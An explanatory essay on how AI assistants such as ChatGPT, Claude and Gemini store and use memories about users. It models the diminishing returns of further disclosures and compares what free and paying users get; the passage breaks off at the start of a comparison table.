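# Memory, heavy use and unequal personalization in AI assistants

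## How does an AI assistant come to know its user?

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a passage usefully. Since 2024 all three companies have added memory, meaning product features that carry information about a user from one conversation into later ones. Memory allows personalization, which means automatically adjusting an answer to the individual user beyond what the current message asks for. Two people who type the same question can now get different answers, and the difference depends partly on how much each of them has used the assistant, told it and paid for it. Whether this leaves some people better served than others, and whether that is unfair, depends first on how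 the assistant gets information about them.

### What the model reads

A language model by itself keeps nothing about a user from one conversation to the next, because conversations don't change the internal parameters set during training. It relies on its context, the text it reads before answering: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the latest message. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief from the Center for Democracy & Technology, explain that even within a single conversation the product creates the impression of remembering, typically by resending the earlier messages to the model with each new one. A new conversation starts without that text. To carry a detail over, the product has to store it outside the model and add it to a later context.

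An assistant "knows" that someone is vegetarian only in the sense that the text it reads includes a line saying so. Without that line, the same model may suggest a steakhouse.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, shows how memory can help a user by comparing two answers to the same question. The user asks what to buy in order to use TTL, a mode in which the camera controls the flash automatically, with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT lists categories of equipment (a compatible flash, a trigger or converter, a cable, parts for the housing) and says that the camera, housing and flash must all match, which leaves the user to work out what fits. With memory, ChatGPT starts from the user's Sony A1 II in a Nauticam housing with two makes of flash. It names a specific trigger and its stock number, warns that probably no single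 trigger will work with both flashes, and picks between them because the user shoots close-ups.

The first of these is the default answer, which the assistant gives to someone it knows nothing about. The difference in value between the two, for this one user, is the personalization gain. OpenAI chose the example to promote the feature, and the question suits it unusually well, since a model that has never read about the user's setup has no information with which to interpret "my setup". The default answer contains no obvious mistake. A user who listed the equipment in one sentence would probably get much the same recommendation without memory. Memory saves the user from typing that sentence and from having to know which details matter. A diver new to photography, for example, may not realize that the make of the housing determines which trigger will fit.

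### Five steps, and how a fact gets lost

The fact that a user does not eat meat can change an assistant's answer only if the user discloses it and the assistant then selects, stores, retrieves and uses it. The fact can be lost at any of these steps.

Disclosure is the information users give an assistant about themselves, on purpose or in passing. Someone may write "I'm vegetarian", or may ask for lentil recipes every week and never use the word. The assistant doesn't learn the fact if the subject never comes up, or if it comes up in the wrong chat or account. Temporary chats in ChatGPT neither create nor update memories, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* add that each account keeps its own memory, so a diet mentioned on a work account does not reach the personal one.

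An assistant's software selects what to keep from a conversation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined chat histories that 80 ChatGPT users had requested under European data-protection law and donated to research. In the 1,058 conversations that produced at least one memory, users sent 22,971 messages and ChatGPT wrote 2,050 notes, or about one note for every eleven messages. The rate would be lower if conversations that produced no memories were included. Only 4% of the notes followed a message with an explicit request, such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT wrote the other 96% without one. The researchers identified requests by searching for a list of trigger words, so they would have missed requests worded differently, but it is very unlikely that this happened often enough to change the overall finding. In practice, then, a user's remark is kept if the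 system rates it as useful for later.

By default, Claude does not store information about health, religion, politics and similar subjects. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of what Claude will remember once the user has switched a setting on. Without that setting, Claude would presumably still remember that a user dislikes meat, but it might not remember a diet that follows from a religious belief. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) stated a similar aim for health details. Dash and colleagues nevertheless found health information in the memories stored about 35% of their participants. The exact share is uncertain because it relies on labels from a language model, which matched those of human annotators about three-quarters of the time.

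An assistant can also distort a fact when selecting what to save. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana." Similarly, if a user asked for a meatless menu for a visiting aunt, the assistant could record that the user is vegetarian. But a language model acting as judge rated 77% of the notes as direct statements or paraphrases of what the user had written and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported notes may have come from uploaded files that the judge never saw.

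A stored note can disappear or go out of date. Users delete notes, and on company plans an administrator who turns off Claude's memory deletes it for everyone in the organization. Notes can also be lost when the product changes. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that when the company moved users to a new memory design in 2026, anyone who noticed a gap could export the old memory until 9 September and paste the missing part back in. Other notes go out of date because the user changes. If our vegetarian starts eating fish in March, the assistant will keep choosing recipes based on a note from January.

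Retrieval means getting a fact about the user back into the context at the right moment. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when this is likely to improve the answer. Its "Fast answers", introduced in April 2026, are quick replies to common factual questions and don't use memory. Gemini 3 can read a million tokens (fragments of words) at once, but a user's emails and photos often exceed that many times over, as Venkatachary (2026) reports in *Building Personal Intelligence*. Google therefore uses software to select and condense the relevant pieces, a technique it calls context packing. The selection is imperfect, so a user who asks for a summary of last month's activities may get only a fraction of them.

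A model can fail to act on a remembered detail even when that detail is in its prompt. Venkatachary's list of Gemini's known faults includes recommending a steakhouse to a user who mentioned a week earlier that they don't usually eat steak. The user can't tell from such an answer whether the software failed to store the remark, failed to retrieve it, or gave it to a model that ignored it. ChatGPT now lists sources beneath some personalized answers, which reduces the guesswork, but OpenAI warns that the list may omit some of what shaped the response.

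### From separate notes to a running summary

The oldest of ChatGPT's personalization mechanisms still in use is custom instructions, text that the user writes once and that applies to every conversation. A fact such as "I'm vegetarian" is included only if the user thinks to add it, and the user has to update it if it changes.

OpenAI released saved memories in April 2024, after a test that began in February. These are short, separate notes about the user that ChatGPT writes during a conversation and keeps in a list. In the donated chat histories, the model calls an internal tool named "bio" mid-conversation and passes it a sentence, and the tool confirms that it has updated the stored text. The user can read the list and delete any note. In 2026, OpenAI described the system as having depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. This seems inconsistent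 with the 96% of notes that nobody requested, unless a plain statement about oneself counts as a strong cue. The weakness OpenAI stressed was that ChatGPT wrote notes only during a conversation, so the July trip could still be listed as a future plan in September.

In April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on past chats beyond its list of saved memories. This was the first version of a background synthesis, a process that reads past chats between sessions and writes an updated summary of the user. OpenAI calls its version "dreaming". *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) draws on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, which suggested that ChatGPT maintains a detailed summary and inserts it into the context of each new chat. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, had assumed a less crude method, in which ChatGPT searched old conversations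 for passages relevant to each new question.

Willison got ChatGPT to print its summary of him. Most of the text concerned programming, with long passages on Python and databases, but it also mentioned his home town, his cooking and his fondness for pelicans. It ended with statistics on his behaviour, such as his average message length and the age of his account. This evidence is indirect because it comes from questioning the product from outside, but it fits well with OpenAI's own description of a background process. Willison had first noticed the feature when he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and ChatGPT added a sign he hadn't requested, reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. He complained that he could delete individual notes from the old list but had no similar control over the summary.

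For the vegetarian, this changed two of the five steps. The assistant no longer had to note the diet when the user mentioned it, because a later pass over many chats could pick it up. It might also infer a preference from a year of lentil recipes, even if no single message stated it.

The rebuilt synthesis became the main system in June 2026, with the old list still available as an option. OpenAI conceded that the first version of dreaming had never been good enough to stand alone. The new version updates facts as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one, and OpenAI reports that it also recalls relevant facts better. Users can read a high-level summary and correct it in ordinary language, but it may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. The command "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to raise a subject but doesn't delete the original chat or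 file. Users can therefore inspect more than Willison could in 2025, but they have to return to the older system to get a complete line-by-line list.

On some plans, ChatGPT can now also use stored files and a connected Gmail account, so a restaurant booking in a user's email may reveal a diet that the user never mentioned in a chat. Projects, which group related conversations, can limit where such information is used. A project with its own separate memory neither draws on outside chats nor shares information with them. If someone explains their diet while planning a wedding in such a project, ChatGPT can't use what they said there in chats outside it.

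### Claude and Gemini

Claude's first memory design had no user profile. Willison reported that each conversation began blank, and Claude searched the raw text of old chats only when the user asked. Anthropic later added a summary that it refreshed every 24 hours. In August 2026 it replaced the summary for most users with short topic files, which Claude writes during the chat and the user can open and edit individually. ChatGPT made the opposite change that summer, from separate notes to a summary, so the companies have evidently not settled on which works better. Claude can still search old chats as a separate feature on paid plans, and the search is visible on screen when it happens.

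Gemini differs from other assistants in that it can draw on data Google already holds about the user. With the user's permission, it uses Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube as well as past chats and custom instructions. Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes the feature as optional and excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria from its release. Where the feature is available, Gemini could have fifteen years of a person's email to draw on the first time they use it. Using this much personal data also risks wrong inferences. If someone buys heavy-metal tickets as a present for a brother, for example, the receipt may lead Gemini to recommend concerts to the buyer. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* reports that Google was late to add a page where users can read and edit what Gemini remembers. The page lists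 their background, relationships, work and interests.

### Usage, disclosure and quality of service

When OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to past chats in 2025, it wrote that "the more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes." This claim conflates how much people use an assistant, how much they reveal about themselves and how well it serves them.

A programmer who pastes code into ChatGPT all day is a heavy user, meaning someone with a long history on one assistant. His thousands of messages may show that he works in Python and likes short answers, but nothing about what he eats or whom he lives with. If he asks for dinner ideas, he gets something close to the default answer. The answers he gets about code may still be excellent, because the code in his message supplies most of what the model needs. Long use also doesn't always leave saved memories. All 80 participants in the study by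 Dash and colleagues had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, yet the researchers found saved memories for only 65. Some of the other 15 may have switched memory off.

A woman who opens an assistant only four times a year might one evening write a full page about a kidney diagnosis, her vegetarian diet, a separation and the rent. That page would contain more information about her life than the programmer's whole archive contains about his. She would not necessarily get better answers next time, however. Nothing carries over from a temporary chat, and Claude's default settings keep the diagnosis out of memory, even though it would be the most important fact for a later recipe request. If she next asked how to convert a file to another format, none of what she wrote would be relevant.

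## How much does each further disclosure add?

When a user tells an assistant about their taste in food, the first few mentions replace a guess based on people in general with information about this person. Later mentions mostly repeat or refine what the assistant already has, so a user who mentions their taste forty times benefits less than ten times as much as one who mentions it four times.

### A simple model

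Suppose that people's taste for spicy food can be measured on a scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the distribution is bell-shaped, about two-thirds of people lie within one unit of the average. An assistant that knows nothing about a user does best to assume average taste, so its default answer is 0. Each disclosure is a noisy reading of the user's true taste. Someone who asks for a hot curry may like hot food in general, but may also be cooking for a friend or just like that one dish. This noise has a variance of 4 in the model, so a single request reveals little. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements of a real assistant.

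Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the best way to combine the default with the disclosures. After n disclosures, the assistant should multiply their average by n/(4 + n), which pulls the estimate towards the population average. The estimate moves halfway from the default to the disclosures' average after four disclosures, and nine-tenths of the way after 36.

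The error is the squared distance between the estimate and the user's true taste, so a miss of two units counts four times as much as a miss of one. Averaged over everyone, it is

4/(4 + n)

This gives an error of 1 with no disclosures, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after 36. The first four disclosures reduce the error by 0.5, and the next 32 reduce it by only 0.4. The first disclosure removes 0.2, the tenth about 0.02 and the thirty-seventh about 0.002. A longer history always helps on average in this model, but a heavy user soon reaches a point where one more disclosure makes no noticeable difference.

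### The typical user and the unusual one

The average conceals large differences between people. Take someone whose taste lies at distance d from the average. The assistant's estimate misses for two reasons. Because it leans towards the population average, it falls short of the user's true taste by 4d/(4 + n). And because the disclosures are noisy, it also varies by chance, with a variance of 4n/(4 + n)². Squaring the shortfall and adding the variance gives the expected error for this person:

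(16d² + 4n)/(4 + n)²

| Disclosures (n) | Everyone, on average | Person at the average (d = 0) | Person two units away (d = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 36 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Unusual people have by far the most to gain. About one person in twenty lies two or more units from the average, and the default answer serves them badly, so even weak evidence improves it a lot. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask how to treat lower back pain. A physical therapist wants anatomical detail and treatment protocols, and a patient without medical training wants simple instructions. An answer written for the average user would suit neither very well, and neither is likely to explain their background unless asked.

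For someone exactly at the average, the default answer is already perfect, and disclosures can only mislead the assistant. The error peaks at 0.25 after four disclosures, then declines but never returns to zero. In this model, disclosures increase the expected error for anyone whose d² is below 4/(8 + n), which covers 44% of people after four disclosures and still covers 24% after 36. These people lose little compared with what unusual people gain, so disclosures still reduce the average error across the population. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) reaches a comparable condition in the theoretical analysis of its own personalization method. Fitting that method to an individual helps when the correction the person still needs outweighs the noise in estimating it.

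This assumes that the assistant weighs its evidence correctly. If it took the user's disclosures at face value, without adjusting them towards the average, the error after n disclosures would be 4/n. After one disclosure, the error would be 4, four times as large as with no information, and the assistant would need four disclosures to match the default answer. Software that turns one request for a hot curry into the note "User likes spicy food" comes close to making this mistake.

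### Measured curves

Researchers usually study the effect of history using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Many use LaMP, which gives a language model some of a person's earlier writing and tests how well it predicts what that person would produce next. The tasks include writing a headline for a news article, titling a scholarly paper, rewording a tweet, predicting a star rating and sorting news articles into categories. For the writing tasks, the score is based on how many words the output shares with the person's actual text. A later benchmark, LaMP-QA, uses questions about entertainment, lifestyle and society that call for long answers, and another language model scores whether each answer covers the points that matter to the user who asked. A "history item" in these tests is one earlier record, such as a review or a question, so it corresponds only loosely to a disclosure.

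*PersonaFactor* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of history items given to two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, on LaMP-QA. It compared plain retrieval, which adds relevant items from the user's past to the prompt, with a new method that also chooses from a list of 13 general considerations, such as whether an explanation fits what the user already knows. Scores rose quickly with the first few items and then levelled off, much as in the simple model. With more items they sometimes dipped slightly, which the paper attributes to irrelevant or competing preferences diluting the useful ones. Qwen3-8B scored 0.327 without history, 0.416 with the ten most relevant items and 0.442 with the new method as well.

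The value of a history also depends on the model using it. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.492 without history and 0.650 with ten retrieved items. This gain of 0.159 was nearly twice the 0.089 that Qwen3-8B gained from the same number of items. A fixed number of disclosures may therefore become more useful as models improve, although one comparison between two very different models is weak evidence for a trend.

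Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, found an even steeper initial improvement. A model had to write the review that a particular Amazon customer would write of a book, film or CD. It received the item's description, the review's star rating and title, and up to eight of the customer's most recent reviews. The researchers' method added numerical summaries of each past review and of how it differed from other customers' reviews of the same item. The BLEU score, which measures the overlap of word sequences with the real review, jumped when the model received one past review instead of none. Most of the improvement came by the third review, and further reviews added little.

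That first jump overstates the value of a single review, because the comparison with no history also switches off the method's trained components. For book reviews, BLEU was 1.98 without personalization and 13.53 with the full method. When the researchers pasted past reviews into the prompt of the same underlying model, BLEU reached only 3.69, so most of the difference came from training the system to use history. METEOR, a second measure of similarity, fell slightly for CD reviews when the history grew from zero to one review, then rose again with more. The researchers suspect that a single review was too noisy or uninformative. In the simple model, a few disclosures can do harm for the same reason.

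Qiu and colleagues also tested who gains most by splitting customers into two halves according to how far their writing was from the average. On the CD task, personalization helped the more distinctive half more, as the simple model predicts. It also helped the less distinctive half, which the model does not predict. With the illustrative numbers above, the half of the population nearest the average would do worse with history than without it until the assistant had about twenty disclosures, yet these customers gained with eight reviews or fewer. One likely reason is that a whole review reveals much more than a request for a curry. Another is that the model covers a single preference, whereas a reviewer who is close to the average overall can still have an unusual vocabulary or sense of humour. Hardly anyone is typical in every respect, so a short history probably harms well below 44% of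 people.

Recommender systems, which rank products or posts for each user, provide data on longer histories. *PRISM* (2026) reports that one such system's prediction error fell by 0.06% when it kept 26 past events for each user, 0.10% with 76, 0.13% with 135 and 0.17% with 240. Each doubling of the history made this reduction about 1.38 times as large. Each additional event therefore helped less, but the benefit diminished much more slowly than in the simple model, in which the first 26 disclosures bring 87% of all possible benefit.

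The difference may lie in how much each event reveals. With a noise variance of about 70 instead of 4 and a suitable scale, the formula reproduces the measured gains fairly well (0.06, 0.11, 0.14 and 0.17%). At 240 events, the system would still be more than a fifth short of its ceiling. An event in a recommender's log is presumably weaker evidence of what someone wants than a sentence typed to an assistant, so histories of hundreds of events can remain worth extending. The same may hold when users seldom state their preferences outright and an assistant has to infer them from passing remarks.

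### Starting from almost nothing

A system faces a cold start when it must serve someone with little or no history. Even a very short history can help. *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation* (2026), a paper on a recommender built around a language model, compared users who had at most three past interactions to those who had more. Personalization improved recommendations for both groups, though by a larger percentage for users with more history.

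An assistant can personalize better for new users by drawing on other users' histories. Sui and colleagues built a system that learns 32 reusable adjustments to a language model from many people's histories. For a new user, it selects the adjustments that fit the available history and the current request, then fits only eight numbers to that person. They compared it with an approach that trains 4.19 million separate parameters for each user. The results on LaMP's news-classification task were as follows.

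| Method and history | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.783 | 0.536 |
| Separate parameters, one record | 0.793 | 0.536 |
| Shared adjustments, one record | 0.806 | 0.560 |
| Shared adjustments, full history | 0.822 | 0.621 |

Macro-F1 is a score that weights rare and common categories equally. With one record, the shared adjustments improved this score but the separate parameters did not. This is expected under the Bayesian model, in which an estimate from little evidence should stay close to what is known about people in general.

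Returns also diminish faster for accuracy than for Macro-F1. A single record brought 59% of the total gain in accuracy but only 28% of that in Macro-F1. The rest of the history seems to have helped mainly with rarer categories, where one example is unlikely to be informative. Some of the gain at one record must come from training on other people's histories, so Sui and colleagues' figures don't isolate the value of the record.

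An assistant can also deal with a cold start by asking questions. Bose and colleagues designed a method that asks a new user five questions before answering. It first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. After each reply, it uses Bayes' rule to update its estimates of the user's preferences, including those it never asked about, and picks the next question by how much the reply should reveal.

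The researchers tested this on medical, mathematical, commonsense and social reasoning problems. Each problem had 20 to 30 preferences on which users could differ, but a typical user cared about only two to four, so most randomly chosen questions would have been irrelevant. The answers matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time by the benchmark's measure, against 68.5% for a system that learned what to ask by trial and error. The users were simulated, replied briefly and volunteered nothing. The test also left out preferences that recur across many tasks, which are the ones a stored profile would cover most easily.

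In the simple model, a direct question works well because the reply contains less noise than a passing remark. If a clear reply has a noise variance of 1 instead of 4, one reply reduces the average error to 0.5, as much as four passing remarks do. An occasional user who answers one good question, or writes one good sentence in their custom instructions, could catch up with someone who has made passing remarks for weeks. But asking the wrong questions can make a model's answers worse. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation of leading models in which 29% of attempts to find out a user's preferences produced answers that fitted the user worse than a generic answer did.

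### When tastes or topics change

The simple model assumes that a person's taste never changes, so old disclosures remain as informative as new ones. If tastes instead drift around the same population average, and a tenth of the variance is new by the time of the next disclosure, even an assistant that discounts old disclosures optimally can't bring its error at the next request below 0.5. It would reach that error after only four disclosures from someone whose taste never changed.

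An assistant that weights every disclosure equally would eventually do worse as the history grew. Its error would fall to about 0.55 after eight or nine disclosures, then rise to 0.64 after twenty and 0.97 after a hundred. By then its answers would be hardly better than the default, because the average of a long, changeable history is a poor guide to the present.

Some measured curves do peak this way. *MoF* (2026), which personalizes language models without access to their internal parameters, varied how many recent interactions went into its numerical summary of a user. The method predicted product ratings best with about 128 interactions, and its headlines were also best at a moderate history length. *MoF* suggests that a moderate history preserves relevant preferences while limiting the influence of older behaviour. However, a similar peak could occur because longer histories also contain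 more material unrelated to the current task.

A disclosure on one topic may also reveal little about another. Suppose tastes in films and food have a correlation of 0.3. An assistant that knew a user's taste in films exactly would still have 91% of the default error when it suggested dinner. Bose and colleagues therefore treat cold start as a problem that recurs, even for users with long histories, whenever a task falls outside those histories.

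Even within one kind of task, a user's needs vary from request to request. Sui and colleagues measured how much eight possible adjustments to the model would improve its performance on different requests. The pattern of benefits was more consistent within one user's requests than across users, so personal history was informative. But differences between the same user's requests accounted for 61% of the variation in benefits in news classification and 83% in the other classification task, so an assistant that knows a user well may still need to read the current request closely.

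### When stored facts go unused

The simple model assumes that every disclosure is used in the estimate. A real assistant may lose some disclosures or retrieve only a few, in which case its answer is based on less evidence than the user has provided. If it retrieves ten at a time, the average error can't fall below 4/14, or about 0.29, however many it has stored. A longer history then helps only by giving the assistant a better selection to choose from.

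*Personalize-then-Store* (Kim et al., 2026) tested memory over histories of a realistic length. Language models wrote the conversations of 20 fictional users, covering 15 to 20 months in one version and 25 to 32 months in another, with up to a million tokens per user. Some conversations belonged to long projects whose details would matter later, and others were one-off requests. The same subject could be either, since one person may plan a honeymoon over many months while another asks a single question about trains. The researchers then checked whether each important fact was still in memory, whether a search returned it among the top five entries, and whether a model could use those entries to answer a question about it.

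The tested systems could normally keep only 200 entries and removed the oldest first when full. A further disclosure can therefore make the memory less useful, because a note about a one-off request may push out a fact that the user still needs. When the researchers told the systems in advance which conversations belonged to long projects, the systems kept more of the important facts and answered more questions correctly. The benefit was larger with limits of 100 and 200 entries than with 500.

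Without that help, the systems had difficulty identifying what was worth keeping. The best method, which maintained a running outline of the user's projects, did only slightly better than treating all conversations alike. It also failed when a user finished a project and went back to asking one-off questions on the same subject, because it kept assigning the new conversations to the old project. These results show that the length of a person's history is a poor guide to how much of it remains available. But the study by In and colleagues used invented users and a small memory, so it doesn't measure how often commercial assistants lose facts.

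A fact can also reach the model and make no difference. In *Less is More* (2026), recommendation agents built on language models did no better with 50 past purchases than with five. The paper offers several possible reasons: models often overlook information in the middle of a long text, recent purchases may already capture a person's current interests, and the exact next purchase may be hard to predict.

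*APeB* (2026) gives some support to the first kind of explanation, in which the information is present but the model fails to use it. It tested language models on personalized shopping and found that they did better with a user's own history than with a shuffled or altered one, so they did use some personal information. But adding more history gave them limited benefit, whereas a recommender trained specifically on such data improved substantially when given users' histories. The slow but continuing gains in *PRISM* also came from a specialized recommender. For a general assistant, the benefit of a longer history may therefore level off well before the useful information in it runs out.

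## What do paying users get that free users do not?

By late 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all offer memory for free. Paying ChatGPT users get earlier access to new kinds of memory, more capacity, recall that goes further back in old chats, a stronger model and extra sources of information such as email. The first few facts an assistant learns about someone usually help the most, so these extras probably matter less to most people than the free basics. It is hard to tell how much less, because OpenAI describes the memory on each plan with words like "limited" and "expanded" and gives few numbers.

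ChatGPT's personal plans are Free, a low-cost plan called Go, Plus at $20 a month, and Pro, which OpenAI sells at $100, $200 or $500 a month.

### How long free users of ChatGPT waited

| Feature | First paid release | Free release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | April 2024 | By September 2024 | 4 to 5 months |
| Use of past chats | 10 April 2025 | 3 June 2025, recent chats only | 8 weeks |
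| Background synthesis | 10 April 2025 | After 4 June 2026 | More than a year |
| Saved files and Gmail as sources for memory | 5 May 2026 | None announced by 2 December 2026 | Almost 7 months so far |
| Connected bank accounts (US only) | 15 May 2026 | 2 October 2026 | 4½ months |

OpenAI's first test of saved memories, in February 2024, included a small number of free users. Plus subscribers got the general release in April, and free users had it by 5 September.

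The next improvement reached free users sooner, but in a reduced form. From April 2025, ChatGPT could draw on all of a Plus or Pro subscriber's past conversations. In June, free users got what OpenAI called a "lightweight" version for "short term continuity", while subscribers kept a "longer term understanding". The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) reports that the free version recalled only recent chats.

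This lightweight version apparently did not use background synthesis. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was "only now" able to offer free users a version of dreaming that was good enough and practical to run at scale. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* also reports that free accounts would get dreaming for the first time. Free users therefore waited at least fourteen months for this feature.

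It is unclear whether all free users have the rebuilt synthesis yet. OpenAI released it to Plus and Pro users in the United States on 4 June 2026 and promised it to Free and Go users, and to other countries, within weeks. On 12 June it was still extending the update across plans and countries. OpenAI did not announce that the free release was complete in its release notes up to the end of October, or in the copies in Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which run to 2 December. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence of a delay, because OpenAI had said it would notify users individually inside ChatGPT.

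Vonk (2026) mentions in *Which AI assistant?*, a comparison on a Dutch website, that he noticed no memory in free ChatGPT that September. However, he had set up Claude far more thoroughly and may have given ChatGPT little to remember.

### What still differs in ChatGPT

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* described memory as "limited" on the free plan, "expanded" on Plus and "maximum" on Pro. Go offered "longer memory", but this may have little to do with remembering users across conversations. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go* explains the phrase as a larger context window, which lets the model read more text at once.

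A clearer difference is how much of a user's chat history ChatGPT draws on. Free users can keep an unlimited history, but according to *ChatGPT Free Just Got Smarter*, a guide to the 2026 changes, ChatGPT personalizes their answers using only a reduced set of recent chats, while Plus subscribers get a synthesis covering several years. In January 2026 ChatGPT also became more reliable at finding specific details in old chats, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* reports that only Plus and Pro users got this.

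Two people can therefore disclose the same things and get different answers. Suppose a free user and a subscriber each mentioned a nut allergy in 2024 and never again. If ChatGPT wrote a saved memory at the time, both benefit from it. If it didn't, the subscriber's synthesis might still include the allergy, but the free user's recent chats don't mention it. The difference matters less for tastes that change, because recent chats are the best guide to them. A free user who upgraded would presumably get the older facts back, because the chats are still in the account.

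Subscribers also get more memory capacity, which OpenAI doubled for Plus and Pro in June 2026 without publishing the old or new limit. The benefit of doubling depends on how much information the assistant already has. In the simple model of taste for spicy food, going from four disclosures to eight reduces the average error by 0.17, while going from 36 to 72 reduces it by only 0.05. Extra capacity helps little if it holds more evidence about the same preference. It helps more when someone uses ChatGPT for a job, a renovation and an elderly parent's care, because notes on one subject might otherwise displace notes on another.

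OpenAI does give figures for custom instructions, and in July 2026 it raised the limit from 1,500 characters to 5,000 for Plus, Pro and organizational plans. The announcement did not mention Go, and Vonk found the free limit still at 1,500 in September. 1,500 characters is about 250 words, enough for a person's job, household, diet, main projects and preferred style of answer. The extra 600 words or so on paid plans probably hold less important details. But free users have to work out for themselves which facts to include, which background synthesis would do for them.

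Projects can also hold files, such as a client's brief or a set of medical letters, which ChatGPT can use in every chat within the project. Vonk puts the limit at five files on the free plan and 25 or 40 on paid ones. OpenAI's own information about what Plus adds is inconsistent. Its June pricing page advertised projects as a benefit of Plus but marked them as available on Free in the detailed comparison below. The same page advertised custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with fixed instructions, as a benefit of Plus, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* says that no personal plan allows users to create new ones. Vonk advises trying a feature on a free account before subscribing for it.

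### Why cost created the gap

Saved memories take little extra computing, because the model writes a sentence during a conversation it is already processing. Background synthesis takes additional computing between conversations, and OpenAI has to provide it for hundreds of millions of users, most of whom do not pay for a subscription.

As an example with invented numbers, if synthesis cost 50 cents per user each month, it would take up 2.5% of a $20 monthly subscription. For 100 million free accounts, it would cost $50 million a month, with no subscriptions to cover it. A fivefold reduction would lower the cost to 10 cents per user, or $10 million a month for the free accounts.

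OpenAI reports that it cut the computing needed to serve dreaming to free users to about a fifth of what it was, and says this is why it could start offering them the feature. It hasn't published the cost, so outsiders can't judge how close the free version is to covering it.

According to the same announcement, these efficiency gains made room for the doubled capacity on Plus and Pro. The gains therefore gave free users a new feature and expanded one that subscribers already had. If this pattern continues, free users will keep getting better memory but may not catch up with subscribers.

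Advertising may also help pay for free memory. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* presented ads as a way to keep offering ChatGPT for free or at a low price. By June 2026, OpenAI had begun introducing ads for Free and Go users in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United Kingdom, while Plus and Pro still had none.

### How price affects personalization indirectly

Message limits used to restrict how much free users could tell ChatGPT. In August 2026, OpenAI gave Free and Go users unlimited text chats, subject to rules against abuse. They still have limits on file uploads and images, so a free user can describe a long medical history but may not be able to upload all the letters that document it.

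Context length limits how much of that information the model can use at once. In June 2026, the standard model on the free plan had a context window of 27,000 tokens, of which the user's input could take up about 12 pages. The rest had to hold OpenAI's instructions, the user's memories and the model's own working, so a long document and a detailed set of memories had to share limited space. Paid plans offer more context, which leaves more room for both. Free users have changed models since June, so the 27,000-token figure may have changed.

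The models also differ. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in August free accounts could use only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family. In October OpenAI moved Free and Go users to GPT-6 Luna and gave Plus and Pro users GPT-6 Sol. In November it moved Plus and Pro users to GPT-6.2 but announced no such change for Free and Go users.

A stronger model can make better use of the same memory, as Su and colleagues found when they gave equally long histories to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-8B. An assistant also has to follow remembered requests, such as one never to suggest restaurants with steep stairs. In OpenAI's own tests, as copied by Releasebot, GPT-6.2 scored 78.1% on following especially challenging instructions, up from 62.5% for GPT-6. The figures don't include Luna, so they don't measure the gap between paying and free users. Free users can narrow that gap somewhat by pressing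 a "Think" button, which makes ChatGPT reason for longer about a hard question.

Connected accounts may make the largest difference, because they contain information that the user never has to type. On every ChatGPT plan, users can connect certain apps and ask about their contents, such as when a flight mentioned in their iCloud mail leaves. On Plus and Pro only, ChatGPT also uses Gmail and saved files as sources for memory, drawing on them without being asked.

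On the most expensive plans, ChatGPT can learn from what a user does outside it. In August 2026, OpenAI released Computer History for its Pro and business plans. This optional feature of the macOS app records a user's activity in selected apps and websites, but not screenshots or sound, so that ChatGPT can help continue their work without the user having to explain it at length. Pro subscribers were also the first to get "dots", agents that work between conversations using the apps a user connects to them. Plus subscribers got dots in December, about two months later.

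Some of these sources eventually become free. Pro subscribers in the United States could connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT from May 2026, Plus subscribers from June and free users from October. When OpenAI began to let Americans connect their health records in July, it included the free plan from the start. Evidently, the companies let free users connect even some of the most revealing kinds of personal information.

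### Where other assistants charge

On 6 September 2026, Vonk compared five assistants using their makers' help pages. OpenAI's announcements support most of the ChatGPT row below, while the other rows are based mainly on Vonk's comparison.

| Assistant | Memory and old chats | Custom instructions | Projects | Connected mail and files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
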